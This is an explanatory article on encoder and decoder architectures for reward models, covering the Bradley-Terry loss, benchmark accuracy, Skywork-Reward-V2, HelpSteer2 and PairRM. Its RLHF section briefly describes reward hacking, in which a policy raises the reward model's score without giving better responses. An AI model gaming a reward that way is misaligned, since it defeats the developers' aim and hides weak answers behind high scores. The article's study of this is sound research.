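# Encoder and Decoder Architectures for Reward Models

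## What a reward model computes and how encoders differ from decoders

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would prefer that response to others. Developers use the scores to train language models and to pick the best of several answers. They usually build a reward model by adapting a language model that has already learned to process text. This language model is a transformer, and the two main kinds of transformer are encoders and decoders. In an encoder, each token (a word or a piece of one) can use information from every other token in the text. In a decoder, the kind behind chat systems such as ChatGPT, each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Most current reward models are decoders. Encoders are often far smaller and take less compute to run, and it is an open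 question how much a decoder loses by working in one direction.

*Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie et al., 2023) defines the reward model as a function $r(x, y)$ that maps a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ to a single real number. This definition does not specify an architecture, so either an encoder or a decoder can implement the function. The language model that produces the responses is called the policy.

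### Preference pairs and the uses of a score

Reward models learn mostly from comparisons. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. In an example from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the prompt lists the angles of a triangle as 27, 73 and 80 degrees and asks what kind of triangle it is. The chosen response concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. A rejected response calls it obtuse, claiming that 80 is more than 90.

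The labels can come from human annotators, from another language model, or from the way someone built the pair. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, describes a mixture of 82,000 pairs labeled in more than one of these ways. Some come from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 to 3. The team dropped the pairs with a score of 0, where the annotators found the responses about equal. It also built pairs in which the stronger of two language models wrote the bad response by answering a slightly off-topic rewrite of the prompt. The team argues that these pairs would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

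The best-known use of the resulting scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is only a proxy for what people want, a language model trained hard enough to raise it can earn higher scores without giving better responses, which is called reward hacking.

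Best-of-n selection leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy samples n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$\text{selected response} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r(x, y_j)$$

Data filtering works similarly but at an earlier stage. As Malik and colleagues describe it, a developer samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them with the reward model, and keeps the good ones for a further round of training.

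### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a rule that turns two scores into a prediction about a preference. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden positive strength and assumes that an item wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Lambert derives the form that reward models use by setting each strength to $e^{r}$ and dividing through:

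$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap between the scores enters. A gap of 0 means a 50% preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. (Whether responses with a gap of 1 really win 73% of the time is a matter of calibration, and nothing in the formula guarantees it.)

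Training then maximizes the probability that the model gives to the labels in the dataset, or, equivalently, minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it scores 1 point below, the loss is about 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), so its magnitude is 0.73 for the pair in the wrong order, 0.27 for the pair in the right order, and only 0.05 for a pair that the model already separates correctly by 3 points. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong or barely gets right.

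Now add some constant $c(x)$ to every score for a given prompt. The gap becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and neither the probability nor the loss changes. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because both members of a pair always share a prompt. The comparisons thus fix how far apart two answers to the same question stand, but not the overall level for that question. A score of 2.1 on a cooking question and 0.4 on a legal question do not show that the cooking answer is the better of the two.

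This is harmless for best-of-n, since adding a constant to all n scores doesn't change which response scores highest. It is also harmless in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm in *Nemotron-Cascade*. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from every score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A shared constant raises each score and the mean by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. Filtering data by keeping the top response for every prompt is also safe, but keeping every response in the collection above a fixed score can cause trouble, because the loss doesn't determine the absolute level of the scores.

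### Which tokens each position can use

A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers, which each layer updates. The update uses attention to mix in information from other tokens. For each position, the layer computes weights over the positions it may use and takes a weighted average of their vectors. The attention mask specifies which positions are allowed. The network sets the raw weight of a forbidden position to minus infinity before normalizing, which makes the final weight zero.

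The example text is "The bank was very muddy", with each word counted as one token. Each row below is a position, and an x marks a token available at that position.

```
              encoder        decoder
              1 2 3 4 5      1 2 3 4 5
1  The        x x x x x      x . . . .
2  bank       x x x x x      x x . . .
3  was        x x x x x      x x x . .
4  very       x x x x x      x x x x .
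5  muddy      x x x x x      x x x x x
```

In the encoder all 25 cells are open. In the decoder 15 are: "The" can use only itself, "bank" can use "The" and itself, "was" can use the first three words, "very" the first four, and "muddy" all five. (In common reward-model code, a variable called `attention_mask` usually marks something else, namely which tokens are real text and which are padding.)

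The bottom rows of the two masks are identical, so the last token of a decoder can draw on the whole text when the model scores a response. The difference is in the vectors for the earlier tokens. In the encoder, the vector for "bank" can shift towards the riverside meaning from the first layer, because it can draw on "muddy". In the decoder, the vector for "bank" comes from "The bank" alone at every layer. The final position can still combine "bank" with "muddy" and arrive at the right meaning, but it has to do so in its own vector, starting from a vector for "bank" that is still ambiguous.

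A reward model's input is a prompt followed by a response. In a decoder, the vector for each response token can depend on the whole prompt, which matters most for judging relevance. The prompt's vectors cannot depend on the response, and the vectors for the start of the response cannot depend on its end. If an answer makes a claim in its first sentence and retracts it in its last, the vectors for the first sentence are the same as they would be without the retraction, and only later positions can represent the conflict. It is equally reasonable to argue that this handicaps the decoder or that a large network has ample room in its later positions to compensate, and the attention masks alone are not enough to determine which is right.

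One-way attention also lets a decoder store the vectors of earlier tokens and reuse them when new text arrives (prefix caching), because later text never changes them. In an encoder, each added token can change the vectors of all the others.

### Masked and next-token pretraining

Encoders and decoders learn from raw text in different ways because their masks differ. A decoder learns by next-token prediction. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually follows. The causal mask hides the next token from each position, which could otherwise copy it. An encoder cannot learn this way because its positions can see the tokens that follow.

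Encoders learn by filling in blanks instead. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018 and which became the model for most later encoders, is trained on text in which about 15% of the tokens are selected and most of those are replaced with a special mask symbol. The network learns to recover the original tokens from the words on both sides. In "The ___ was very muddy", for example, it can use the words after the blank to recover "bank". An encoder trained this way is called a masked language model. In each pass over a text, it learns from predicting about one token in seven, whereas a decoder learns from predicting every token, but each of the encoder's predictions can draw on more context.

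Google's T5, from 2019, combines an encoder with a decoder. The encoder processes the input with full two-way attention, and the decoder then writes the output from left to right while also attending to the encoder's vectors. In pretraining, the decoder learns to write out short spans that were removed from a text. An encoder-decoder can serve as a reward model if the prompt and response go into the encoder and the decoder's first output supplies the score. Every response token can then attend to the tokens before and after it, even though the decoder is causal.

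### Four choices that often travel together

When a paper compares an encoder with a decoder, the two models usually differ in both attention direction and pretraining objective. These tend to go together, but a developer can take a decoder pretrained on next-token prediction, remove its causal mask, and train it further with two-way attention. The models also tend to differ in size. The larger version of BERT has about 340 million parameters, whereas the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* starts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a decoder with 72 billion, about two hundred times as many.

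The readout, the way the network produces its score, is a separate design choice. Decoders usually apply a small linear layer to the last token's vector. Alternatively, the score can be the probability of a particular word, such as "yes", or a generative reward model can write its verdict as text. The direction of attention limits these options somewhat. In an encoder, every position has access to the whole text, so any position, or an average over all of them, can summarize it. In a decoder, only the final position has that access, and an average would include vectors that lack part of the response.

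The remaining choice is between pointwise and pairwise scoring. A pointwise model scores one response at a time, while a pairwise model takes both responses in a single input and judges which is better. A standard Bradley-Terry reward model is pointwise, even though its training loss needs two responses per example, because it scores each response in a separate pass and the loss uses only the difference between the scores. The judge prompts that Lambert reproduces from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, are pairwise. The judge receives the answers of assistants A and B one after the other and must give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie.

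Pairwise input lets the network compare two responses detail by detail. A pairwise model's preferences need not fit on a single scale, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a pointwise model cannot do. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 passes with a pointwise model, but comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if each pair runs in both orders. In a decoder, if response A comes first, the causal mask lets the tokens of B attend to A but not the reverse, so the model processes the two responses differently. An encoder has no such built-in asymmetry, though it can still learn a bias towards one position.

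These choices can vary independently in practice. Malik and colleagues ran generative models on their benchmark with two prompts, one to pick the best of four responses and one to rate a single response, and reported the better result for each model. The input changed, but the weights and the mask stayed the same. By contrast, an experiment that compares a small encoder given two responses with a large decoder given one changes the attention, pretraining, input format and size all at once, so any of them could cause a difference in the results.

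### What benchmark accuracy measures

Most such comparisons report accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as their true quality. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, pairs one chosen response with one rejected response, so guessing scores 50%. In five of the six domains of RewardBench 2, the model must score one chosen response above three rejected ones, so guessing scores 25%. This is harder even for a good model. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that won each of them 90% of the time would pass only 73% of the prompts. Only the order of the scores counts in RewardBench and in these five domains. The sixth domain covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and its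 result depends partly on how far apart the reward model's scores are.

Best-of-n depends only on how a reward model ranks the responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, and greater accuracy also seems to help when models are imperfect. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt, all sampled from one 8-billion-parameter policy. They found a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

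In reinforcement learning, however, the size of the gaps between scores matters. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, the policy receives almost no signal about how to change. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the spread of scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance, so, other things equal, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the bound ten times larger. They then built a perfectly accurate reward model with artificially compressed gaps and used it to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. It raised true quality more slowly than models that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own response pairs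 correctly. In these runs, the gain in true quality after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

That negative figure is largely due to the artificial model, which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. "True quality" here also means the score of another reward model, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo a uniform compression of the reward gaps. The result therefore shows that accuracy can fail as a guide, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens. Razin and colleagues add that more accurate models are usually less prone to reward hacking in long runs.

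Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the mismatch also arises because some ranking errors help training. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy produces the mediocre response much more often than the best. With correct rewards, training first raises the probability of the mediocre response and stalls there. If the reward model wrongly scores that response at −1, which a benchmark would count as an error, the policy moves straight to the best response. In experiments with 13 reward models and four policies, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain from training was below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A corrected measure that ignores errors on responses scoring below the policy's average usually correlated better with the gain, but its correlation did not exceed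 0.4 either.

Generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can also differ in how well they train a policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for instance). They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. They also found that RRM-32B more often gave unsound reasons for its correct verdicts (59% of cases against 40% on one benchmark). That these unsound reasons explain the collapse is less certain than the collapse itself, because the comparison covers only two models, and another language model both wrote the reference explanations and graded how well the reward models'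 explanations matched them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* reports that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically led to poor policies, although the top scorer did not necessarily give the best one. Malik and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reinforcement learning runs with 17 reward models. Weak models gave weak policies, but results were nearly flat for benchmark scores from about 50 up to 68. The most harmful factor was training the reward model from a different starting model than the policy's, in which case even high scorers often failed to improve the policy. All 17 shared the policy's tokenizer, and none was a BERT-type encoder. A reward model built on a separately pretrained encoder always has a different starting model from the decoder it scores, so if that finding carries over to encoders, the reward model's benchmark accuracy is decent evidence of how well it will work for best-of-n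 but rather weak evidence for reinforcement learning.

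## The usual design: a causal language model with a scalar output

Developers usually build a decoder reward model from a decoder already tuned for chat. They replace its last layer, which turns vectors into next-token probabilities, with a linear layer that has a single output. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) built its reward model this way from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model. The new layer, often called a scalar head, is tiny. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, so the head has about 4,096 weights. Nearly everything the reward model can distinguish depends on the pretrained network, whose weights preference training then adjusts.

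### From a conversation to a score

An example prompt is "What kind of triangle has angles of 27, 73 and 80 degrees?", with the response "Acute and scalene." The code first applies the base model's chat template, which adds markers at the start and end of the user's turn and of the assistant's response. Each marker is one or a few tokens that appeared throughout the base model's chat tuning. Scoring responses with a different template from the one used in training gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on.

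The tokenizer then converts the text into a list of token numbers, the network looks up a starting vector for each, and the layers update the vectors under the causal mask. The result is one final vector per token. The code keeps only the vector at the marker that closes the response, at position $T$, and the head computes

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T + b$$

where $h_T$ is that vector, $w$ holds the head's weights and $b$ is an optional constant. With three numbers per vector in place of 4,096, suppose $w$ is (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), $b$ is 0 and the correct response gives $h_T$ = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). The score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. If the wrong answer "Obtuse." gives (0.1, −1.0, 0.5), its score is 0, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap of 1.5 into an 82% preference for the correct response.

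The code reads the last token because, under a causal mask, only that position has access to the whole response. The closing marker has an advantage over, say, the final full stop because it is the same token in every input. Its starting vector is always the same, so any difference in its final vector must come from the preceding text. The marker also distinguishes a finished answer from one that breaks off.

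This design depends on finding the right position, and padding can get in the way. A graphics processor scores several responses at once as a rectangular array, so the code fills up the shorter rows with padding tokens. Here are the two responses without their prompts:

```
position      1        2      3         4      5
correct       Acute    and    scalene   .      END
wrong         Obtuse   .      END       PAD    PAD
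```

If the code reads column 5 in both rows, it computes the second score from the vector of a padding token. Common implementations therefore search each row for the last token that isn't padding. That search fails if the developer has reused the end marker as the padding token, as developers often do when a decoder comes without a padding token. The code then skips the real end marker too and reads the vector of the full stop. This is worse if it happens only in training or only in use, because the network can adapt to it when it happens in both.

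When the padding is on the right, causal attention prevents the real tokens from attending to it, because they come before it. When the padding is on the left, the last column is always the correct one to read, but the code has to mask the padding so that the real tokens don't attend to it. An encoder needs that mask whichever side the padding is on.

Truncation can do more damage. If the code cuts a long input at the end, it removes the closing marker and the response's conclusion, and the head computes the reward from a mid-sentence token's vector. If the prompt alone fills the length limit, both responses are cut entirely, so the two inputs are identical and the model learns nothing from the pair. Cutting from the start keeps the end of the response but can remove the question. These errors may not crash the program, so poor accuracy may be the only symptom.

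### Skywork-Reward-V2 and its smallest model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how well this plain design can perform with enough good data. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. Four start from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and four from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Inputs could be up to 16,000 tokens long, so most examples fit without being cut.

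The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first of two stages, human annotators checked pairs under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models labeled further pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs, tested it on the human-labeled ones, and then looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. They added up to eight similar pairs for each mistake, up to four for a correct prediction with 60% confidence, and only one for a correct prediction with 90% confidence. Eight rounds of this produced roughly a million pairs.

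The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. It then kept a pair from the remaining pool if the pair's original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

Liu and colleagues tested the resulting models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the scores on the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and the average over all seven. The last three rows show decoder reward models from other teams.

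| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
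| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 82.0 | 39.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 70B | 93.9 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 |

The 0.6B model is the most relevant one to compare with encoders because it has less than twice as many parameters as the larger BERT. Its average is 12 points higher than that of InternLM2-reward, a decoder three times its size, and only 3 points lower than that of the best earlier 70B model. An encoder of similar size that comes close to a 70B decoder from 2024 therefore only matches what a small decoder has already done.

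However, the 0.6B model has some large weaknesses that are not visible in its average score. On RewardBench 2 it trails INF-ORM by 15 points. More than half of that gap comes from the domain with several right answers per question, where it scores 34.0 against 86.2. It is also well behind on factual accuracy (58.2 against 74.1), though slightly ahead on mathematics (71.6 against 69.9). On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it picks the right answer 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. INF-ORM does no better, at 54.0%, but the 8B Llama version reaches 86.5%. A policy trained against the 0.6B model could probably gain reward by improving its style alone.

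There is good evidence that curation, not just volume, produced these results. In an early version of the pipeline, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial training set did not improve the model. In a separate test of one round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by humans raised it by 2.3. About 290,000 carefully filtered pairs were enough for an 8B model to outperform the previous best 70B model.

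Some of the advantage may still come from similar preferences in the models that labeled the training data and the benchmarks. GPT-4o helped label the training data, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind RMB, one of the seven benchmarks. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. It beat their own model by 11 to 19 points on parts of RewardBench that GPT-4 had labeled, but by at most 2.2 points on comparable parts that humans had labeled. Similar preferences cannot explain the whole advantage, because the V2 models also do well on tests with checkable answers.

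### What the base model and the data contribute

Two 8B models in the table have the same training data and type of head, but their averages differ by 6.5 points, so the starting model still mattered after training on 26 million pairs.

Malik and colleagues studied this effect more systematically for RewardBench 2. They trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models with different starting models, datasets and training settings. The clearest result was that the best scores were higher when training started from a chat-tuned model. With the same preference data, the best reward model built on the raw pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, and the best built on Meta's chat version scored 72.8. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the figures were 68.2 and 73.3. All these models use causal attention, and those in each pair have the same size and original pretraining.

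Increasing the Llama chat model from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its score from 72.8 to 76.1, a smaller gain than chat tuning produced at 8 billion. The comparison slightly favors the smaller models, because each figure is the best of several runs and the team tried fewer settings at 70 billion.

Skills also carry over from the base model. Reward models built on the Qwen chat model scored 71.6 in mathematics, ahead of the much larger 70B Llama version at 69.9. Later tuning of the base model can also weaken some of these skills. Tulu 3 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. A reward model built on the preference-tuned 8B version did better on factual accuracy, mathematics and questions with several right answers than one built on the earlier instruction-tuned version. But it scored lower on safety (86.0, down from 89.8) and on spotting off-topic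 answers (85.5, down from 88.9).

The effect of the training data depends on the domain. Malik and colleagues compared 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork release. The instruction-tuned Tulu model scored 93.7 on telling relevant from off-topic answers when trained on the Skywork pairs, against 71.3 with the Tulu pairs. On factual accuracy, it scored 62.9 with the Skywork pairs and 74.3 with the Tulu pairs. Combining the two sets gave the best average for every starting model tested with all three options. For Qwen, the combination scored 73.3, about 9 points above either set alone. Differences in preference data can therefore produce a gap of several points between two architectures, regardless of how their attention works.

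### Comparisons or ratings as training data

The same scalar head can also be trained by regression on absolute ratings. Annotators rate each response separately, and the network learns to predict the rating by minimizing squared error. Comparing regression with Bradley-Terry training used to be difficult because public datasets had either ratings or preferences, but not both. Wang and colleagues released both for the same prompts and responses. Their annotators rated each response, including its helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, and then said which of the two was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). After the team removed pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no clear preference, 6,766 pairs remained for training.

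They tried three versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Let $g$ be the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regular}} = -\log\sigma(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(g-m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(g)$$

The regular loss does not depend on the strength of the preference. For a stronger preference, the margin loss requires a wider gap between the two scores, and the scaled loss gives the pair more weight. For a gap of 1 and a strength of 3, the regular loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13 and the scaled loss 0.94. At the same strength and a gap of 5, the scaled loss is only 0.02, while the margin loss is 0.13 and still pushes the scores apart.

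All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, the scaled loss scored 92.7, and the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5. RewardBench has 2,985 test items, which implies a sampling error of about half a point, so regression and the scaled loss are practically tied. The regular loss's lower score suggests that developers should use information about preference strength when they have it, but the evidence comes from one small dataset and one base model. Training first on ratings and then with the scaled loss scored 93.7, and moving the weights further in the direction of that second step raised the score to 94.1.

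The two methods differ more in what their scores mean. Regression scores usually stay within the annotators' range, so a 3 means a mostly helpful answer on any prompt, and a developer can safely discard everything below a fixed score. The best model, whose last training step used Bradley-Terry, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on the RewardBench responses. This fits the earlier result that comparisons don't determine the overall score level for each prompt.

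Wang and colleagues also trained the same decoder to pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. Its accuracy was only 90.0, and 88.1 when it wrote a justification first. Size, pretraining and causal mask stayed the same, so the loss of accuracy must come from the changes in readout, input format and training objective, at least with so few examples.

Their final reward model is the Llama-3.1-Nemotron in the table above. It has over 100 times as many parameters as the smallest Skywork model, but it was trained on fewer than 7,000 preference pairs plus the ratings, while the Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs. Across the seven benchmarks, the Nemotron model averages 71.6 and the Skywork model 70.9. Model size and preference data can evidently make up for each other to a large extent.

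### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model takes value biases from its base, as well as accuracy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the ranks of words from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

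For the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as expected if the ranks reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread, was between 0.40 and 0.43. The team calls this a medium effect, although by the usual convention it lies between small (0.2) and medium (0.5). The difference is easier to see in the ten highest-scoring tokens, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama models.

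The ten models came from different developers, so differences in their training data could have caused this. To check, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models themselves assign to these words, and found the same pattern both before and after chat tuning. They also trained new reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was widest at the start of training and then narrowed. With about 77,000 pairs, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through training, without disappearing. Runs with up to 106,000 pairs suggested that about 100,000 are needed to mostly remove it. Reward models trained from Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

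One-word answers are an unusual test, and a bias in them may not much affect the score of a long response. The controlled runs are still strong evidence that the base model causes the difference. They do not show whether the causal mask contributes, because every model tested has one. A reward model built on an encoder would probably also inherit something from its pretraining, but this study did not test any.

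Malik and colleagues found a related bias with longer text. They had reward models rank the answers of eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. The source of the test responses can therefore favor one base model over another, which complicates comparisons between architectures.

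### Why decoders became the default

Developers have several good reasons to use decoders, but most concern what is available, not the direction of attention. The obvious one is size, since public decoders with 70 billion parameters are common, whereas widely used encoders have well under a billion. Two-way attention doesn't prevent anyone from building a larger encoder. Size is connected to the direction of attention only indirectly, because companies build large decoders to write text, and a causal mask suits writing from left to right.

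The same applies to chat tuning, which added 5 to 8 points in the experiments by Malik and colleagues. Developers already tune decoders to answer questions, so a reward model built on one of these decoders gets the benefit without extra work. Encoders rarely receive comparable training, and an encoder that does worse than a chat-tuned decoder may simply lack it.

Long inputs are a weaker reason to choose a decoder over an encoder than they used to be. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, too few for many conversations, while the Skywork models were trained with a limit of 16,000. But BERT's limit comes from how it represents positions, and ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens.

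If the reward model and the policy come from the same family, they can use the same tokenizer, template and training code, which saves work. This favors decoder reward models only because the policy is also a decoder. Malik and colleagues limited their reinforcement learning runs to reward models with the policy's tokenizer because any other choice is complicated to implement.

Causal attention has two advantages for reward models. It permits prefix caching, and it makes a reward model a convenient starting point for the value model in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The value model predicts the eventual reward at every token of a response, using only the text so far. A decoder can make all these predictions in one pass, because each token's vector already excludes later text. An encoder would need a separate pass for each partial response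 to keep its predictions from using words the policy had not yet written. Wang and colleagues started their PPO value model from their reward model, but they got better results from REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that uses no value model and instead compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The policy trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, against 58.6 with PPO. GRPO also uses no value model, so the second advantage matters less than it once did. The causal mask may also cause scoring errors.

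## PairRM: an encoder that reads two responses together

PairRM is a pairwise reward model built on an encoder with about 400 million parameters. Its design comes from LLM-Blender, a system for combining the answers of several language models. In *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) describe a ranker, PairRanker, that finds the best three answers, and a separate model that merges them into a new one. They argue that good answers often differ by only a few words, and that even people find it hard to judge such answers without seeing them side by side. In November 2023, the team released PairRM, a later version of PairRanker, with new training data.

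### One input, two scores

Both versions start from DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder from Microsoft. It learns to detect tokens that a smaller network has swapped into a text, not to fill in blanks, so it isn't strictly a masked language model. The input is the prompt, response A and response B, in that order, each starting with a special marker token.

The model reads its scores from the final vectors of these three markers. It joins the prompt marker's vector to that of A's marker, and a small five-layer network turns the result into a score for A. The same small network computes B's score from the prompt marker and B's marker. The difference between the scores is the model's confidence that A is better:

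$$s_{AB} = s^{A}_{(A,B)} - s^{B}_{(A,B)}$$

The subscript $(A,B)$ shows that each score depends on both responses, so changing B can change A's score. In sample code from LLM-Blender, the prompt is "I love you!" and the two responses are "I hate you!" and "I love you, too!". The difference between their scores is −1.25, so the second response wins.

This readout needs two-way attention because A's marker comes before A's text. In a decoder, the marker's vector could include information from the prompt but not from either response.

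Jiang and colleagues call the network a "cross-attention encoder", by which they mean joint encoding, where ordinary self-attention runs over the combined text so that the tokens of A and B can attend to each other. The term can mislead because PairRanker lacks the separate cross-attention component that lets the decoder in an encoder-decoder such as T5 attend to the encoder's vectors.

Reading two responses together also leaves less room for each. According to LLM-Blender's model card, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, the model accepts 2,048 tokens in total, up to 1,224 of them for the prompt. That leaves at least 412 tokens for each response, and more if the prompt is short. The code cuts off the end of longer responses. It keeps the markers, but the model then evaluates an incomplete response.

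### Training labels

The original ranker was trained on automatic scores instead of human preferences. Each training prompt came with a reference answer from a person, ChatGPT or GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues compared each response with the reference using BARTScore, which is based on the probability that the language model BART assigns to one text given another. The response with the higher score counted as the winner. Five random pairs per prompt were enough for decent results.

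The paper's appendix describes the loss as binary cross-entropy, which for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{winner}}) - \log\big(1-\sigma(s_{\text{loser}})\big)$$

The formula in the main text has only the winner's term. A network could minimize that term by giving every response a high score, so the code presumably includes the loser's term too. With both terms, the loss pushes the winner's score above zero and the loser's below it, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

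For PairRM, the team replaced the BARTScore labels with six preference datasets, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chat models. The model card lists all six as human preferences, although GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one, UltraFeedback.

### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

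To rank a set of responses, PairRanker can compare every pair and combine the results. The default method, MaxLogits, adds up each response's margins over all the others, while MaxWins counts how many comparisons each response wins. A third method needs only N − 1 comparisons for N responses. It puts the responses in random order, compares the first two, and then compares the winner of each comparison with the next response. This finds a winner but doesn't produce a full ranking.

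In practice, the single pass performs almost as well as MaxLogits. Jiang and colleagues compared them on a news summarization task using ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference. The summarizer's default outputs scored 44.56, those selected by the single pass scored 47.29, and those selected by MaxLogits scored 47.39.

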